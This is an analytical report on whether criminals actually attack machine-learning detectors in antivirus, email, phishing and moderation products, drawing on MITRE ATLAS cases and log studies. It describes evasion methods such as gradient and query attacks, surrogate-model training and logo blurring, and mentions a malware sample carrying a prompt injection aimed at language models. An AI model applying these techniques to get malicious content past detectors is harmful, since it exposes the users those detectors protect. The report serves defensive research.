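# Evidence of criminal attacks on machine learning in deployed security products

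## What counts as an attack on a learned detector?

Security products classify files, emails, web pages and running programs as harmful or harmless. Early antivirus software mainly matched files against signatures, which are distinctive byte patterns that analysts picked out from known malware, and blocked any file that contained one. Matching fails on malware that no analyst has seen yet, so vendors added models that learn from examples. A vendor trains a model on large numbers of harmful and harmless files to tell them apart, then ships it with the product or runs it on its own servers. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), such classifiers have been in use for over two decades.

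A learned detector is any part of a security product that uses a machine-learning model to judge files, emails, web pages or behaviour. People who make a living from malware or phishing have an obvious reason to fool it, and researchers have fooled such models many times in experiments. It is harder to establish whether criminals do the same, partly because malware gets past detectors every day for reasons unrelated to the model.

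### Where the models sit

A file classifier examines a program without running it, using features such as the file's layout, the system functions the program calls and the text inside it. An email filter weighs a message's words, sender, links and attachments. A phishing-page classifier looks for signs that a web page is imitating a known brand. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial phishing-page classifier that combines several image models, including one that matches logos to brands and one that finds login forms. The classifier gives each page a confidence score and passes uncertain pages to human analysts.

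Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors what running programs do and can stop them. Microsoft has described a behaviour engine that monitors more than 500 attack techniques, any of which can trigger closer analysis by cloud models. The newest tools are large language models, which read a suspicious script or file and write a summary or proposed verdict for an analyst.

None of these detectors works alone. Microsoft lists sixteen engines in its Defender Antivirus, eight on the customer's device and eight in the cloud. Seven of the cloud engines use machine learning, and the eighth applies rules written by experts. Microsoft labels only one of the engines on the device as machine learning. The others include a memory scanner, a set of heuristic rules, and an emulator that unpacks a program and examines how it would behave. Facebook also places its content classifiers behind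 several other layers of defence. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in some products, an input that matches a known signature may be diverted before it reaches a model.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that the vast majority of studies examine standalone neural networks. Defeating a model on its own doesn't show whether the product around it would have failed. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that security evaluations should cover the whole system.

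### Scores, thresholds and the decision to block

A typical model gives each input x a score f(x), here between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more likely to be malicious. The vendor picks a threshold t. In simplified form, the product follows this rule:

Block x if f(x) ≥ t, or if any other layer fires.

An attacker therefore has to bring the score below t and also avoid setting off every other layer.

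Vendors choose the threshold t largely by how many false alarms they can tolerate, since blocking a customer's legitimate software is costly. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey with its own experiments on Windows malware models, set each model's threshold so that one harmless file in a thousand would trigger an alarm. The thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, so a file with a score of 0.6 would be blocked under one model and pass under another. At those settings, the models caught between 49 and 96 percent of the malware in the test set and missed the rest even though nobody was attacking them.

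Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a real case in which a learned detector narrowly missed malware. On the morning of 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded ransomware that posed as a Flash update. Defender held the file and sent it to the cloud, where a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6 percent. The default threshold for blocking was 90 percent, so the file ran. Meanwhile, Microsoft's systems ran a copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing suspicious programs. A second network, which could also use the observed behaviour, put the probability at 90.7 percent. The product blocked the file when a tenth customer downloaded it, 14 minutes after the first, but the ransomware had already run on nine machines.

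Microsoft noted that a customer willing to accept more false alarms could have avoided infection by setting a lower threshold. It reported no sign that the ransomware's creators had designed the file to lower its score. The file may have scored below the threshold simply because it was new.

### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial examples

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a detector lets it through. Apruzzese and colleagues found that in machine-learning papers the word refers only to inputs that a trained model misclassifies, while security engineers use it for any way of getting past a detection mechanism. The broader sense is more useful for reading incident reports, since an attacker wants the malware to run and has little reason to care which component failed.

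Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data or feedback a detector learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first known example to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers showed that a spam filter began to flag legitimate mail after it trained on spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. Malware classifiers are open to similar poisoning because some of their training data comes from shared platforms where anyone can submit files.

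An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to see. Altered malware must still work as a program, but it matters less whether a person could notice the change.

One way to make adversarial examples is a gradient-based attack, which calculates which small changes move the model's score most. The calculation yields a gradient, a list showing how strongly each part of the input pushes the model towards error. Eykholt and colleagues give the standard procedure for images, which repeats one step many times:

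x′ = clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

L measures how wrong the model is about x, and ∇L is its gradient. The attacker shifts every part of the input by a small amount α in the direction that increases L, which for a malicious file means lowering its score. The clip operation then trims the result to keep it close to the original.

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's internals. An attacker without them can use a gradient-free attack, which involves submitting altered inputs, observing the returned scores or verdicts, and keeping the changes that help. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Programs are harder to alter than photographs because a careless change to a file can stop it from running. *Adversarial EXEmples* avoided this problem by editing parts of the file that do not affect what the program does. Its new attacks on research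 models altered, on average, about 2 percent of the data that the target model could read.

### A repacked file

Suppose a criminal's file scores 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90, so the product blocks it. (The numbers are invented.) The criminal then repacks the file, compressing or encrypting the program inside a new wrapper that unpacks it when it runs. The repacked file scores 0.62, so it gets through unless another layer of the product blocks it.

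The model was plainly evaded, but nothing here shows that the criminal knew a model existed. Malware authors had ordinary reasons to repack files. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, describes packing as a way to change a file's signature and so avoid signature-based detection. MITRE has a separate entry for attacks on models, *Evade AI Model*, which covers data crafted by an attacker to stop a model from identifying what the data contains.

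Repacking a file can change its score a lot because models can learn to rely on features that don't reflect malicious behaviour. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained malware classifiers on different mixtures of packed and unpacked files. They used a tool that approximates a model with a simple decision tree to list the features behind its verdicts, then inspected those features by hand. At least 85 percent of the important features were traces of packing, file metadata or stray fragments of text, while under 15 percent reflected malicious behaviour.

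Repacking could lower a file's score from 0.97 to 0.62, but a criminal could not count on such a drop. Most packed files in the source data were malicious, so a model could learn to treat packing as a warning sign, and repacking would then raise the score. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites earlier work in which common packers left parts of the file untouched and so did little to hide it from a classifier.

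The example illustrates two kinds of evasion that reports of "AI evasion" often fail to distinguish. General evasion would help against any detector, while attackers use ML-specific evasion because a learned model is judging the input. A practical test is whether the change would have been worth making if the product had contained no model. Repacking usually would have been, but adding a few hundred bytes that serve only to lower a classifier's score would not have been.

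ML-specific evasion does not have to involve mathematics. A phisher who blurs a logo because he has heard that image models recognize logos is attacking the model, however crudely, but one whose logo is blurred only because he copied a bad image is not. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a criminal who keeps repacking a file until the product stops blocking it is responding to the product's verdict, but may not know or care whether a model or a signature produced it.

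### Four questions for grading a case

The outcome of an attack can differ from the intention behind it in this way, so a single label such as "real-world attack" leaves out too much. Asking four questions about each case allows a finer grading.

1. Who acted: a criminal, a state, a researcher, or someone unknown? Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, count an event as real-world only if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. They found that many published "real-world" cases fail this test. A researcher who defeats a commercial product has shown that the thing is possible, which is valuable, but has not shown that any criminal does it.

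2. Was the target a learned part of a deployed product? An attack on a model that exists only in a laboratory does not qualify. Nor does an attack that switches the security software off, since that would work equally well on a product with no model in it.

3. What shows intent to defeat that part? A low score is no evidence, as the repacked file illustrates. A series of variants that differ only in bytes without a function would be suggestive. A seized tool that contained a copy of the vendor's model would be strong evidence, as would an attacker's own messages about it. Proof of method is rarer still: Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the only way to be certain an attacker had used gradients would be to ask the attacker.

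4. What was the outcome? The model may have been fooled while another layer caught the attack, the whole product may have been bypassed, or the attack may have gone on to cause a loss.

The target of the 2017 ransomware was a learned part of a deployed product, and the file got past the product and harmed nine customers. The case does well on every question that Microsoft's account can settle except the third, because intent to beat the model is missing.

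NIST includes a face-recognition case among real evasion attacks. US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get forged driving licences past ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The actor was an alleged criminal, the system was in use, the deception was deliberate and money was at stake. But a wig might also fool a human clerk, so even this case is not a clear example of ML-specific evasion. It also concerns identity checks, a different kind of product from those that judge files and emails.

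### What the grading is worth to a defender

Vendors can make a model "robust" by training it to resist adversarial examples. According to Raff and colleagues, this takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on everyday inputs, so whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

Their calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors are equally harmful. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy given up for robustness. The ordinary model then errs on (1 − p)(1 − A) + p of its inputs, and the robust one on 1 − A + z. These rates are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are adversarial, the robust model has to be at least 94.05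 percent accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of training it.

If only one input in 10,000 is adversarial, the tolerable loss falls below a hundredth of a percentage point, a limit few robust models could meet. But successful attacks and ordinary errors seldom do equal damage. If each successful attack does a hundred times the damage of an ordinary error, the same calculation gives a tolerable loss of about 0.94 points, even at one in 10,000.

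Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models on these grounds, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that practitioners already give such attacks low priority. Antivirus is one of the harder cases for that advice because vendors ship their models to anyone who buys the product, so an attacker can study their own copy. Raff and colleagues accept that robust training may be one of the few workable defences in that situation.

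The estimate of p is only as good as the grading behind it. A vendor that counted every repacked file as an adversarial attack would get a high estimate and might pay for resistance to small, calculated changes when better unpacking or closer behaviour monitoring would have stopped more malware. Counting only proven gradient-based attacks would push the estimate close to zero and leave out phishers who blur a logo to fool the model.

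## What do MITRE ATLAS and other incident databases contain?

The best-known list of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a free catalogue that covers AI systems of every kind. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 68 case studies. Only three describe real events in which someone appears to have targeted malware or phishing detection, and the attacker is unknown in all three.

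### How ATLAS works

ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of the methods hackers use against ordinary computer networks. A "tactic" is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. Each case study describes one attack in steps and links every step to a technique. MITRE divides a tax fraud in Shanghai into eight steps, from collecting face photos on an online black market to sending invoices for a shell company.

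Each case study has a type, either "Incident" for a real event or "Exercise" for a test, usually by researchers. It also lists the actor, the target and a date, and all but one of the incidents list who reported them.

Reporting to ATLAS is voluntary. People submit cases, or MITRE and its partners write them up. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing to the Secure AI project, which began in 2024 and produced more than 20 new case studies. The organisations include banks and industrial firms, as well as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, which sell security products with detectors based on machine learning. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit cases, moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and widened its coverage of large language models and AI agents.

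### Counting the cases

The July 2026 ATLAS file contains 68 case studies, numbered 0 to 67. Its type field classifies 50 as exercises and 18 as incidents. ATLAS does not group incidents by the attacker's goal, so the grouping below comes from reading each description.

| What the attacker went after | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing detection | 3 | Mutant ransomware files on VirusTotal; phishing pages with altered logos; the Skynet malware sample |
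| Identity checks | 3 | Shanghai tax office; ID.me; the ProKYC tool |
| Software and machines used to build or run AI | 5 | PyTorch; Ray clusters; Hugging Face; Amazon Q; Postmark |
| Access to commercial AI models, or their abilities | 3 | Stolen cloud accounts; Storm-2139; copying of Claude by rival labs |
| Ordinary espionage targets, using malware that calls an AI service | 2 | SesameOp; LAMEHUG |
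| A public chatbot | 1 | Microsoft's Tay |
| An exposed code repository | 1 | Clearview AI |

Most of these incidents do not involve fooling a detector. In the PyTorch case, for example, someone uploaded a malicious software package under the same name as a legitimate one, and it stole data from the machines that installed it, which happened to belong to people who work on machine learning.

The Hugging Face case comes closer because malicious attackers evaded a security tool on an AI platform. Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models, and it scans uploads for malicious code. According to MITRE, unknown attackers uploaded model files that were apparently corrupted on purpose. The malicious code ran before the files failed to load, and the scanner missed it because it needed to load the whole file. But the attackers exploited the way the scanner read files, and nothing in the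 account indicates that the scanner used a learned model, so the case fails the second of the four questions.

MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), a release note, counted 15 ATLAS case studies, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 in September 2025. ATLAS then added 35 cases in ten months, more than doubling the total. Of these, 27 are exercises and eight are incidents. About 30 concern language models, AI agents or the tools around them, and only one, Skynet, concerns malware or phishing detection. The growth reflects what researchers and the Secure AI project were working on, so it does not show that attacks doubled.

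### The incidents that involve detection

Put to the four questions, the three relevant incidents come out as follows.

| Case | Who acted? | Learned part of a deployed product? | Sign of intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal mutants (2020) | Unknown | Indirectly: samples from which vendors' models may learn | Many variants of one ransomware file, made with a code-altering tool | Several vendors labelled the files as ransomware, though most would not run |
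| Phishing pages with altered logos (2022) | Unknown | Yes, in a commercial phishing detector | Changes to the logos that seemed designed to defeat image models | One model missed the pages; other parts of the detector flagged them |
| Skynet sample (2025) | Unknown | No particular product | Text addressed to a language model | No effect on the models that researchers tried |

The VirusTotal case is the hardest to assess. VirusTotal is a shared platform that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines, and vendors draw samples from it. MITRE credits the security company McAfee with the discovery but cites no published source and gives no reason for the uploads. They could have come from a criminal hoping to corrupt training data or from a student trying out the tool. MITRE still classifies the case in ATLAS as training-data poisoning.

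Skynet is the case with the clearest intent and the least effect. Its author put a prompt injection in the file, which is text meant to make a language model follow new instructions instead of doing its task. The malware was unfinished. It gathered files from the victim's machine but never sent them anywhere.

The phishing pages are therefore the best case of the three. "Unknown" matters less here than for the other two, since anyone who puts up a working phishing page is a criminal. The detector was in commercial use, and an altered input did fool one of its models, but the attack failed because the rest of the detector caught the pages. The entry also adds no independent evidence, because its source is the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues used in the previous section.

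So ATLAS contains no incident in which a known criminal got malware or a phishing page past a whole product by fooling its model.

Identity checks are different because a criminal who fools the model can get money directly. In Shanghai, two people used modified phones to feed a government face-recognition service videos made from still photos, in which the faces blinked. The blinking is good evidence of intent, since a system that expects a live face would not have accepted a still photo. The scheme began in 2018, and MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million. The man who wore wigs to get past ID.me filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and collected at least $3.4 million, more than the $2.5 million that prosecutors first alleged. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months for this and another fraud. ProKYC, a tool its makers sell to criminals, produces fake identity documents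 and matching selfie videos to get through the "know your customer" checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, though its entry documents no particular theft. All three entries name or describe the actor.

### What researchers did to similar products

Five of the 50 exercises concern security products, and they are much better documented than the incidents.

Two of them come from Palo Alto Networks, a security company. In the first, its researchers trained a stand-in for a model that detects the web traffic infected machines use to receive orders. After they removed header fields that such traffic does not need, the detector rated it harmless with more than 80 percent confidence. The second involved domain names that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) generate automatically. Inserting a single string into each name cut the detection rate for 16 botnet families from above 70 percent to below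 25 percent.

The other three exercises went after named commercial products:

- Researchers at Skylight Cyber switched on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus software and discovered a second model that could overrule the main one. They then got malware through by adding features of files that the product already trusted.
- A team at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. The team collected enough scores to train a copy of the filter, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real one rated as safe.
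- Kaspersky's researchers attacked their own company's cloud model. They worked out which features the product sends to the cloud, trained a stand-in on the model's verdicts and ran a gradient-based attack against it. Most of the altered files then got past the real model.

These accounts describe exactly what the attacker did and why, which the incident entries rarely can. They fail only on the first question, because no criminal was involved. The Palo Alto cases also leave some doubt about the second. MITRE lists the company's own products as the targets, but the figures appear to come from substitutes, a model trained on similar data in one case and a publicly available model in the other.

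All five exercises date from 2019 to 2021, and the Proofpoint researchers published their code. Criminals have therefore had years to copy the methods, but none of the 18 incidents describes anyone doing so. This is weak evidence against widespread copying, because a criminal who copied a method successfully would have had no reason to tell anyone.

The entries for all five exercises name the vendor, but no incident entry names a malware or phishing product that attackers fooled. The phishing entry lists its target only as a "Commercial ML Phishing Webpage Detector".

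### Labels and dates

The label "Incident" in MITRE ATLAS does not always mean that a malicious actor was involved. In 2020, researchers at the security firm spiderSilk found that Clearview AI, which supplies face recognition to police forces, had misconfigured the server that held its source code. Anyone could register an account, and the researchers found passwords, copies of the company's apps and storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE labels this an incident, but the entry lists researchers as the actor and describes damage to the face-recognition model only as something a bad actor could have done.

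ATLAS gives a very similar case the opposite label. In January 2026 a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant, and obtained passwords and keys through some of them. ATLAS lists that as an exercise. The same researcher then published a booby-trapped add-on for ClawdBot, which 16 real users downloaded and ran within eight hours. His version only displayed a warning, and ATLAS lists it as an exercise too. If the label depends on who acted, the Clearview case is also an exercise, and the totals become 51 and 17.

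ATLAS dates the phishing pages to December 2022, but the entry was created on 29 September 2025. MITRE described the September 2025 release as adding one new case study submitted by a user, and the phishing case is the only one that fits that description. For almost three years, anyone who searched ATLAS for attacks on phishing detectors would have missed its best example, although the research behind it was already public.

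The dates in ATLAS are also unreliable. The entry for the PyTorch attack of December 2022 has a creation date in February 2022, ten months before the attack. The Kaspersky exercise has the same creation date, although MITRE had already announced it in October 2021. ATLAS dates the Cylance exercise to 7 September 2019, but the researchers' own post about it appeared on 18 July. These errors don't affect a count of the entries, but a chart of attacks per year drawn from these fields would partly show when entries were recorded.

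### What the maturity ratings mean

Since September 2025, MITRE has also rated ATLAS techniques on three levels, according to the evidence for their use. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter present the rating as a way for defenders to tell mature threats from emerging ones.

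In the July 2026 file, the technique *Evade AI Model* has the top rating, Realized. The technique covers any AI model, and a single real case is enough for the rating. The Shanghai tax fraud and the ID.me wigs are both filed under it, so the rating doesn't show that criminals have attacked malware detectors.

The ratings of narrower techniques are more informative. ATLAS divides the making of adversarial examples into several methods:

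| Method | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manual modification | Changes the input by hand, by guesswork or trial and error | Realized |
| White-box optimization | Calculates the changes with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-box optimization | Sends queries to the model and adjusts the input to its answers | Demonstrated |
| Black-box transfer | Calculates the changes on a stand-in model, then tries them on the real one | Demonstrated |

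MITRE has evidence of real attackers altering inputs by hand, but none that it accepts of real attackers using the calculated methods common in the research literature. The altered logos fit the first row.

ATLAS rates its technique for obtaining ready-made attack tools as Realized. The technique's description mentions well-known research libraries for generating adversarial examples, but two of the incidents behind the rating used other kinds of tools. The VirusTotal mutants were made with a program that rewrites a file's code, and the Shanghai fraud used software for animating photographs. ATLAS gives its lowest rating, Feasible, to flooding a detection system with junk so that analysts waste their time on false alarms. That is surprising for such a crude idea, and it may only mean that nobody has submitted a case.

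### ATT&CK and observed behaviour

ATT&CK is based on what defenders have seen real attackers do, and it is much larger than ATLAS. Its October 2026 release covers 182 groups of attackers, 61 campaigns and 971 pieces of software, according to the summary in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The release adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. The summary does not mention attacks on AI-based detection.

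The closest match is a passage in an ATT&CK entry about invisible characters. According to the passage, some attackers may use these characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents that AI systems process. This description could apply to either an email filter built on a language model or an office assistant that summarises the inbox. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre that runs Secure AI, reproduces the passage on its site.

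The lack of any mention of ML-specific evasion in ATT&CK is weaker evidence of its absence than ATT&CK's size suggests. ATT&CK describes what an attacker did to a file or a machine, and seldom which part of a security product failed as a result. If a gang repacked its malware specifically to lower a model's score, an analyst would record it under *Obfuscated Files or Information*, along with every other packed file. ATLAS links many of its techniques to a counterpart in ATT&CK, but *Evade AI Model* has none. The behaviour that ATT&CK records could therefore include ML-specific evasion that no one can identify as such.

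### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, and groups reports of the same event. Researchers who searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, got two hits for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Those numbers are small, but a keyword search can miss relevant articles and return irrelevant ones. A journalist is more likely to write that someone "tricked" or "got around" a system than to use the word "evasion", and a hit may be about a research demonstration. The eight hits may also come from fewer than eight events, since one article can contain both terms and several articles can cover the same story. A more basic problem is that newspapers report what readers can understand and victims can describe. If a hospital loses its records to ransomware,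 the news will cover the loss but not the score an antivirus model gave the file, which the hospital usually doesn't know.

Four ATLAS case studies link to entries in the AI Incident Database: the Tay chatbot, software packages that language models invented, stolen access to cloud models, and ProKYC. Only ProKYC involves fooling a model that checks something, and it belongs with the identity cases. Because the lists share cases, adding up their totals would count some cases twice, such as ID.me, which appears in both ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy.

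The OECD's AI incidents monitor automatically gathers news reports from around the world, so it has a wider reach than a database that depends on volunteers and editors. It also tracks "hazards", events that could have led to harm but did not, which might include an evasion attempt stopped by a second layer of defence. Because the monitor relies on the press, it can pick up a face-recognition fraud that reached the courts in another country, but it is unlikely to pick up a file that slipped past a classifier unless someone has already published the story.

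### From cases to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of attack happens. The phishing pages show that attackers sometimes alter their inputs to suit a model, and the ID.me and Shanghai cases show that fooling an identity check can be very lucrative. A catalogue of cases cannot provide p, the share of inputs that are adversarial, which the defender in the previous section needed. Estimating p requires a count of attacks and a count of all the inputs that detectors examined, and none of these databases has either.

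Working backwards from the entries does not help much. Before an attack on a learned detector appears in ATLAS, four things have to happen: someone notices it, recognises that the model was the target, makes it public, and gets it into the catalogue. If N is the number of attacks and each step lets through a share s of the cases that reach it, the expected number of entries is:

entries = N × s⁴

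ATLAS has three relevant entries, if all three count. If half of the cases survived each of the four steps, the total number of cases, N, would be about 48. If only one in ten did, N would be about 30,000. Both rates are invented, and real ones would differ from step to step. Three entries could therefore mean that only a few people have tried such attacks, or that the attacks are a routine part of the malware trade.

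The exercises do not narrow the range, because they reach ATLAS more easily than incidents do. Researchers know that the model was the target because they chose it, and they normally want to publish. The ratio of 50 exercises to 18 incidents therefore partly reflects who writes up their work, and gives very little evidence of whether researchers or criminals attack more often. A better estimate has to start before the first of the four steps, with a vendor's own logs, which contain the unreported attacks among all the ordinary inputs.

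## What did researchers find when they searched detection logs?

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a leading security company whether its analysts came across adversarial examples in their daily work. To answer this, they searched the logs of the company's phishing-page detector. The phishing case in ATLAS is based on that search.

### One month of a phishing detector's log

The researchers focused on the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain, and these went to human analysts.

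Two of the researchers searched screenshots of the uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples. They worked independently and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped at 100 candidates, after reviewing about 4,600 pages. The pages they rejected had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a brand's new logo or a background that keeps changing, like Netflix's.

They then examined the 100 candidates in detail to work out what had made the detector unsure.

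| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring make it harder for software to read the text in an image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Misspellings such as "Passwrd" make words that a detector might search for harder to find.

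The researchers thought it unlikely that any of these tactics came from a gradient calculation, partly because the simple changes worked and phishers had little reason to try anything harder. They concluded that real attackers do try to evade image-based phishing detectors, with some success.

The reviewers found about one candidate evasive page in every 46 uncertain pages they read. If the unread half was similar, the month's log held about 200 candidates. ATLAS records all of them as a single incident, so counting ATLAS entries can greatly understate the number of evasive pages.

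### Did the pages get through?

Apruzzese and colleagues write only that the detector analysed the 100 pages poorly. They do not report whether customers could open a page while an analyst was deciding.

In MITRE's more specific account, the brand-matching model missed the pages but other components flagged them. The ATLAS entry lists Norton Research Group, where two of the paper's authors worked, as the reporter, so the extra detail may come from people who knew the system. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how people react to such pages, reuses the same 100 pages and describes them as having bypassed the detector.

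These accounts are consistent if "flagged" means that the other components raised enough suspicion to send the page to an analyst. In that case the product neither blocked the page automatically nor passed it as safe, so "bypassed" is too strong a word.

### What a sample of uncertain pages leaves out

A detector that passes some pages to analysts needs two thresholds. In simplified form, with a score f(x) that rises with suspicion:

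- Block x if f(x) ≥ b.
- Send x to an analyst if a < f(x) < b.
- Allow x if f(x) ≤ a.

The researchers saw only the middle group. If a phisher's changes pushed a page's score below *a*, the detector confidently allowed the page, which kept the most successful attacks out of the sample. A gradient-based attack can keep lowering the score until it is well below the threshold, whereas blurring a logo by hand may lower it only part of the way. The sample therefore overrepresents crude methods, and the absence of calculated attacks is weak evidence about the pages that got through.

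Phishers could not see the detector's scores, which is another reason to doubt that many were calculating their changes. To test his page, a phisher had to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. By contrast, contestants in an evasion contest described in the same paper received a score for every attempt. A phisher could still have calculated changes on a stand-in model and hoped they would also work on the real one, as Kaspersky's researchers did with malware.

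The selection also depended on human judgement. Someone who copies the wrong logo in a hurry produces a page that looks evasive, so the 100 pages probably include some accidents. Even a deliberate change may not have been aimed at ML, because altering an image also defeats a simple comparison with a stored copy. But a blurred logo makes the page less convincing to victims, so a phisher is unlikely to blur one without a reason. Disguised "log in" wording is even stronger evidence that the phisher expected software to read the page.

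The study therefore supports the claim that, in one month at one vendor, phishing pages with simple alterations left a commercial machine-learning detector unsure often enough for two people to find 100 of them. It cannot show how often phishers evaded the detector completely, or rule out that some used gradient-based attacks.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe a much larger search in a related field, content moderation. They studied sexual images that advertisers posted on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that forbid explicit content, to promote pornography, gambling and other illicit products. Content moderation filters are not security products, but the advertisers face a problem similar to that of phishers, because they have to get an image past a classifier while keeping it appealing to human viewers.

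An advertiser has to leave his contact details readable and some of the sexual content visible. The researchers built a search tool around those two needs. It worked in four steps:

1. Keep only images that contain text or a QR code.
2. Find the people in each image.
3. Run a purpose-built classifier on each person separately, so that distortions elsewhere in the picture matter less.
4. Submit any image with explicit content to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and keep it if at least one of them missed it.

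The team collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018, and the tool found 4,353 evasive ones, or about one in 930. All four detectors missed 35.6 percent of these. Each detector alone caught between 28 and 40 percent. These rates are low partly because the tool discarded every image that all four had caught.

The count is somewhat uncertain. In a test on 500 images, 91 percent of the images the tool reported were evasive, and it found 85 percent of the evasive ones. Half of the test images were evasive, though, and the share of false reports can be much higher when only one image in a thousand is. The paper describes the final images as confirmed, which suggests that people checked them.

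Nearly half of the images had added noise. About a third had something covering the sensitive areas, a quarter were rotated and a fifth were blurred. Many combined several of these changes. In one campaign of 1,325 images, 1,238 were variants of a single picture.

Intent is clearer here than in the phishing log, because changes that block software but leave a picture usable for people are unlikely to be accidents. Of 1,430 QR codes in the images, 595 could not be read by a common open-source scanner but still opened in WeChat, the app the intended customers would use. Advertisers also replaced the names of messaging apps with slang, emoji or similar-sounding words.

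Yuan and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples like those in the research literature, which are clean-looking images with almost invisible changes, that fooled all four detectors. They found none, even when they included images without any advertising. To check that their search tool could have found such images, they made 200 of them with a gradient-based method aimed at Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, but the search tool caught 196. The phishing study did not include a similar check.

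The control covers only one method and one target model, and the researchers accept that someone who knew how their tool worked could evade it. A bigger limitation is that they looked for faint changes, while an advertiser does not need to be subtle and could leave calculated noise plainly visible. Almost half of the images contained visible noise. Yuan and colleagues describe it as random, but the search would not have picked it out if someone had calculated it.

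Unlike incident databases, the study reports both the number of attacks and the number of inputs, which gives an attack rate. That rate does not carry over to other settings. A smaller search of Twitter found six such images among 80,000, or about one in 13,000. The researchers attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, where platforms regularly remove explicit content, so advertisers have more reason to disguise it. If that is right, p, the share of inputs that are adversarial, depends partly on how strictly the defender filters.

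### Reported phishing pages and old logos

A search can reveal confident misses if a source other than the detector has already identified the malicious pages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, starting with 15.7 million web addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. Their crawler reached 6.1 million of the pages. After removing error pages and thinning out near-duplicates, they had 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands.

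The researchers tested seven detection models from the research literature, six of them on the full collection. Those six missed an average of 38.6 percent of the pages that imitated brands the models knew. Many of these misses were not caused by clever attackers. A model called Phishpedia compares the logo on a page with a stored list of genuine ones. Adding 103 images of newer logo versions to its list of 3,064 raised its detection rate from 74.5 to 88.0 percent, eliminating more than half of its misses.

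Ji and colleagues also reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 from each of the six models. They sorted the misses of the four models that rely on logos into possible evasion strategies, including several familiar from the 2022 log:

| Feature of the missed page | Phishpedia | PhishIntention | Involution | PhishZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo looks like the genuine one | 26.4% | 44.5% | 24.0% | 64.9% |
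| Outdated logo | 19.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Logo removed | 8.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Altered colours | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Some of these features may not be deliberate strategies. A logo may be outdated because the phisher copied the page years ago and never updated it. The percentages show which features accompany a miss, and the share that phishers introduced on purpose must be smaller.

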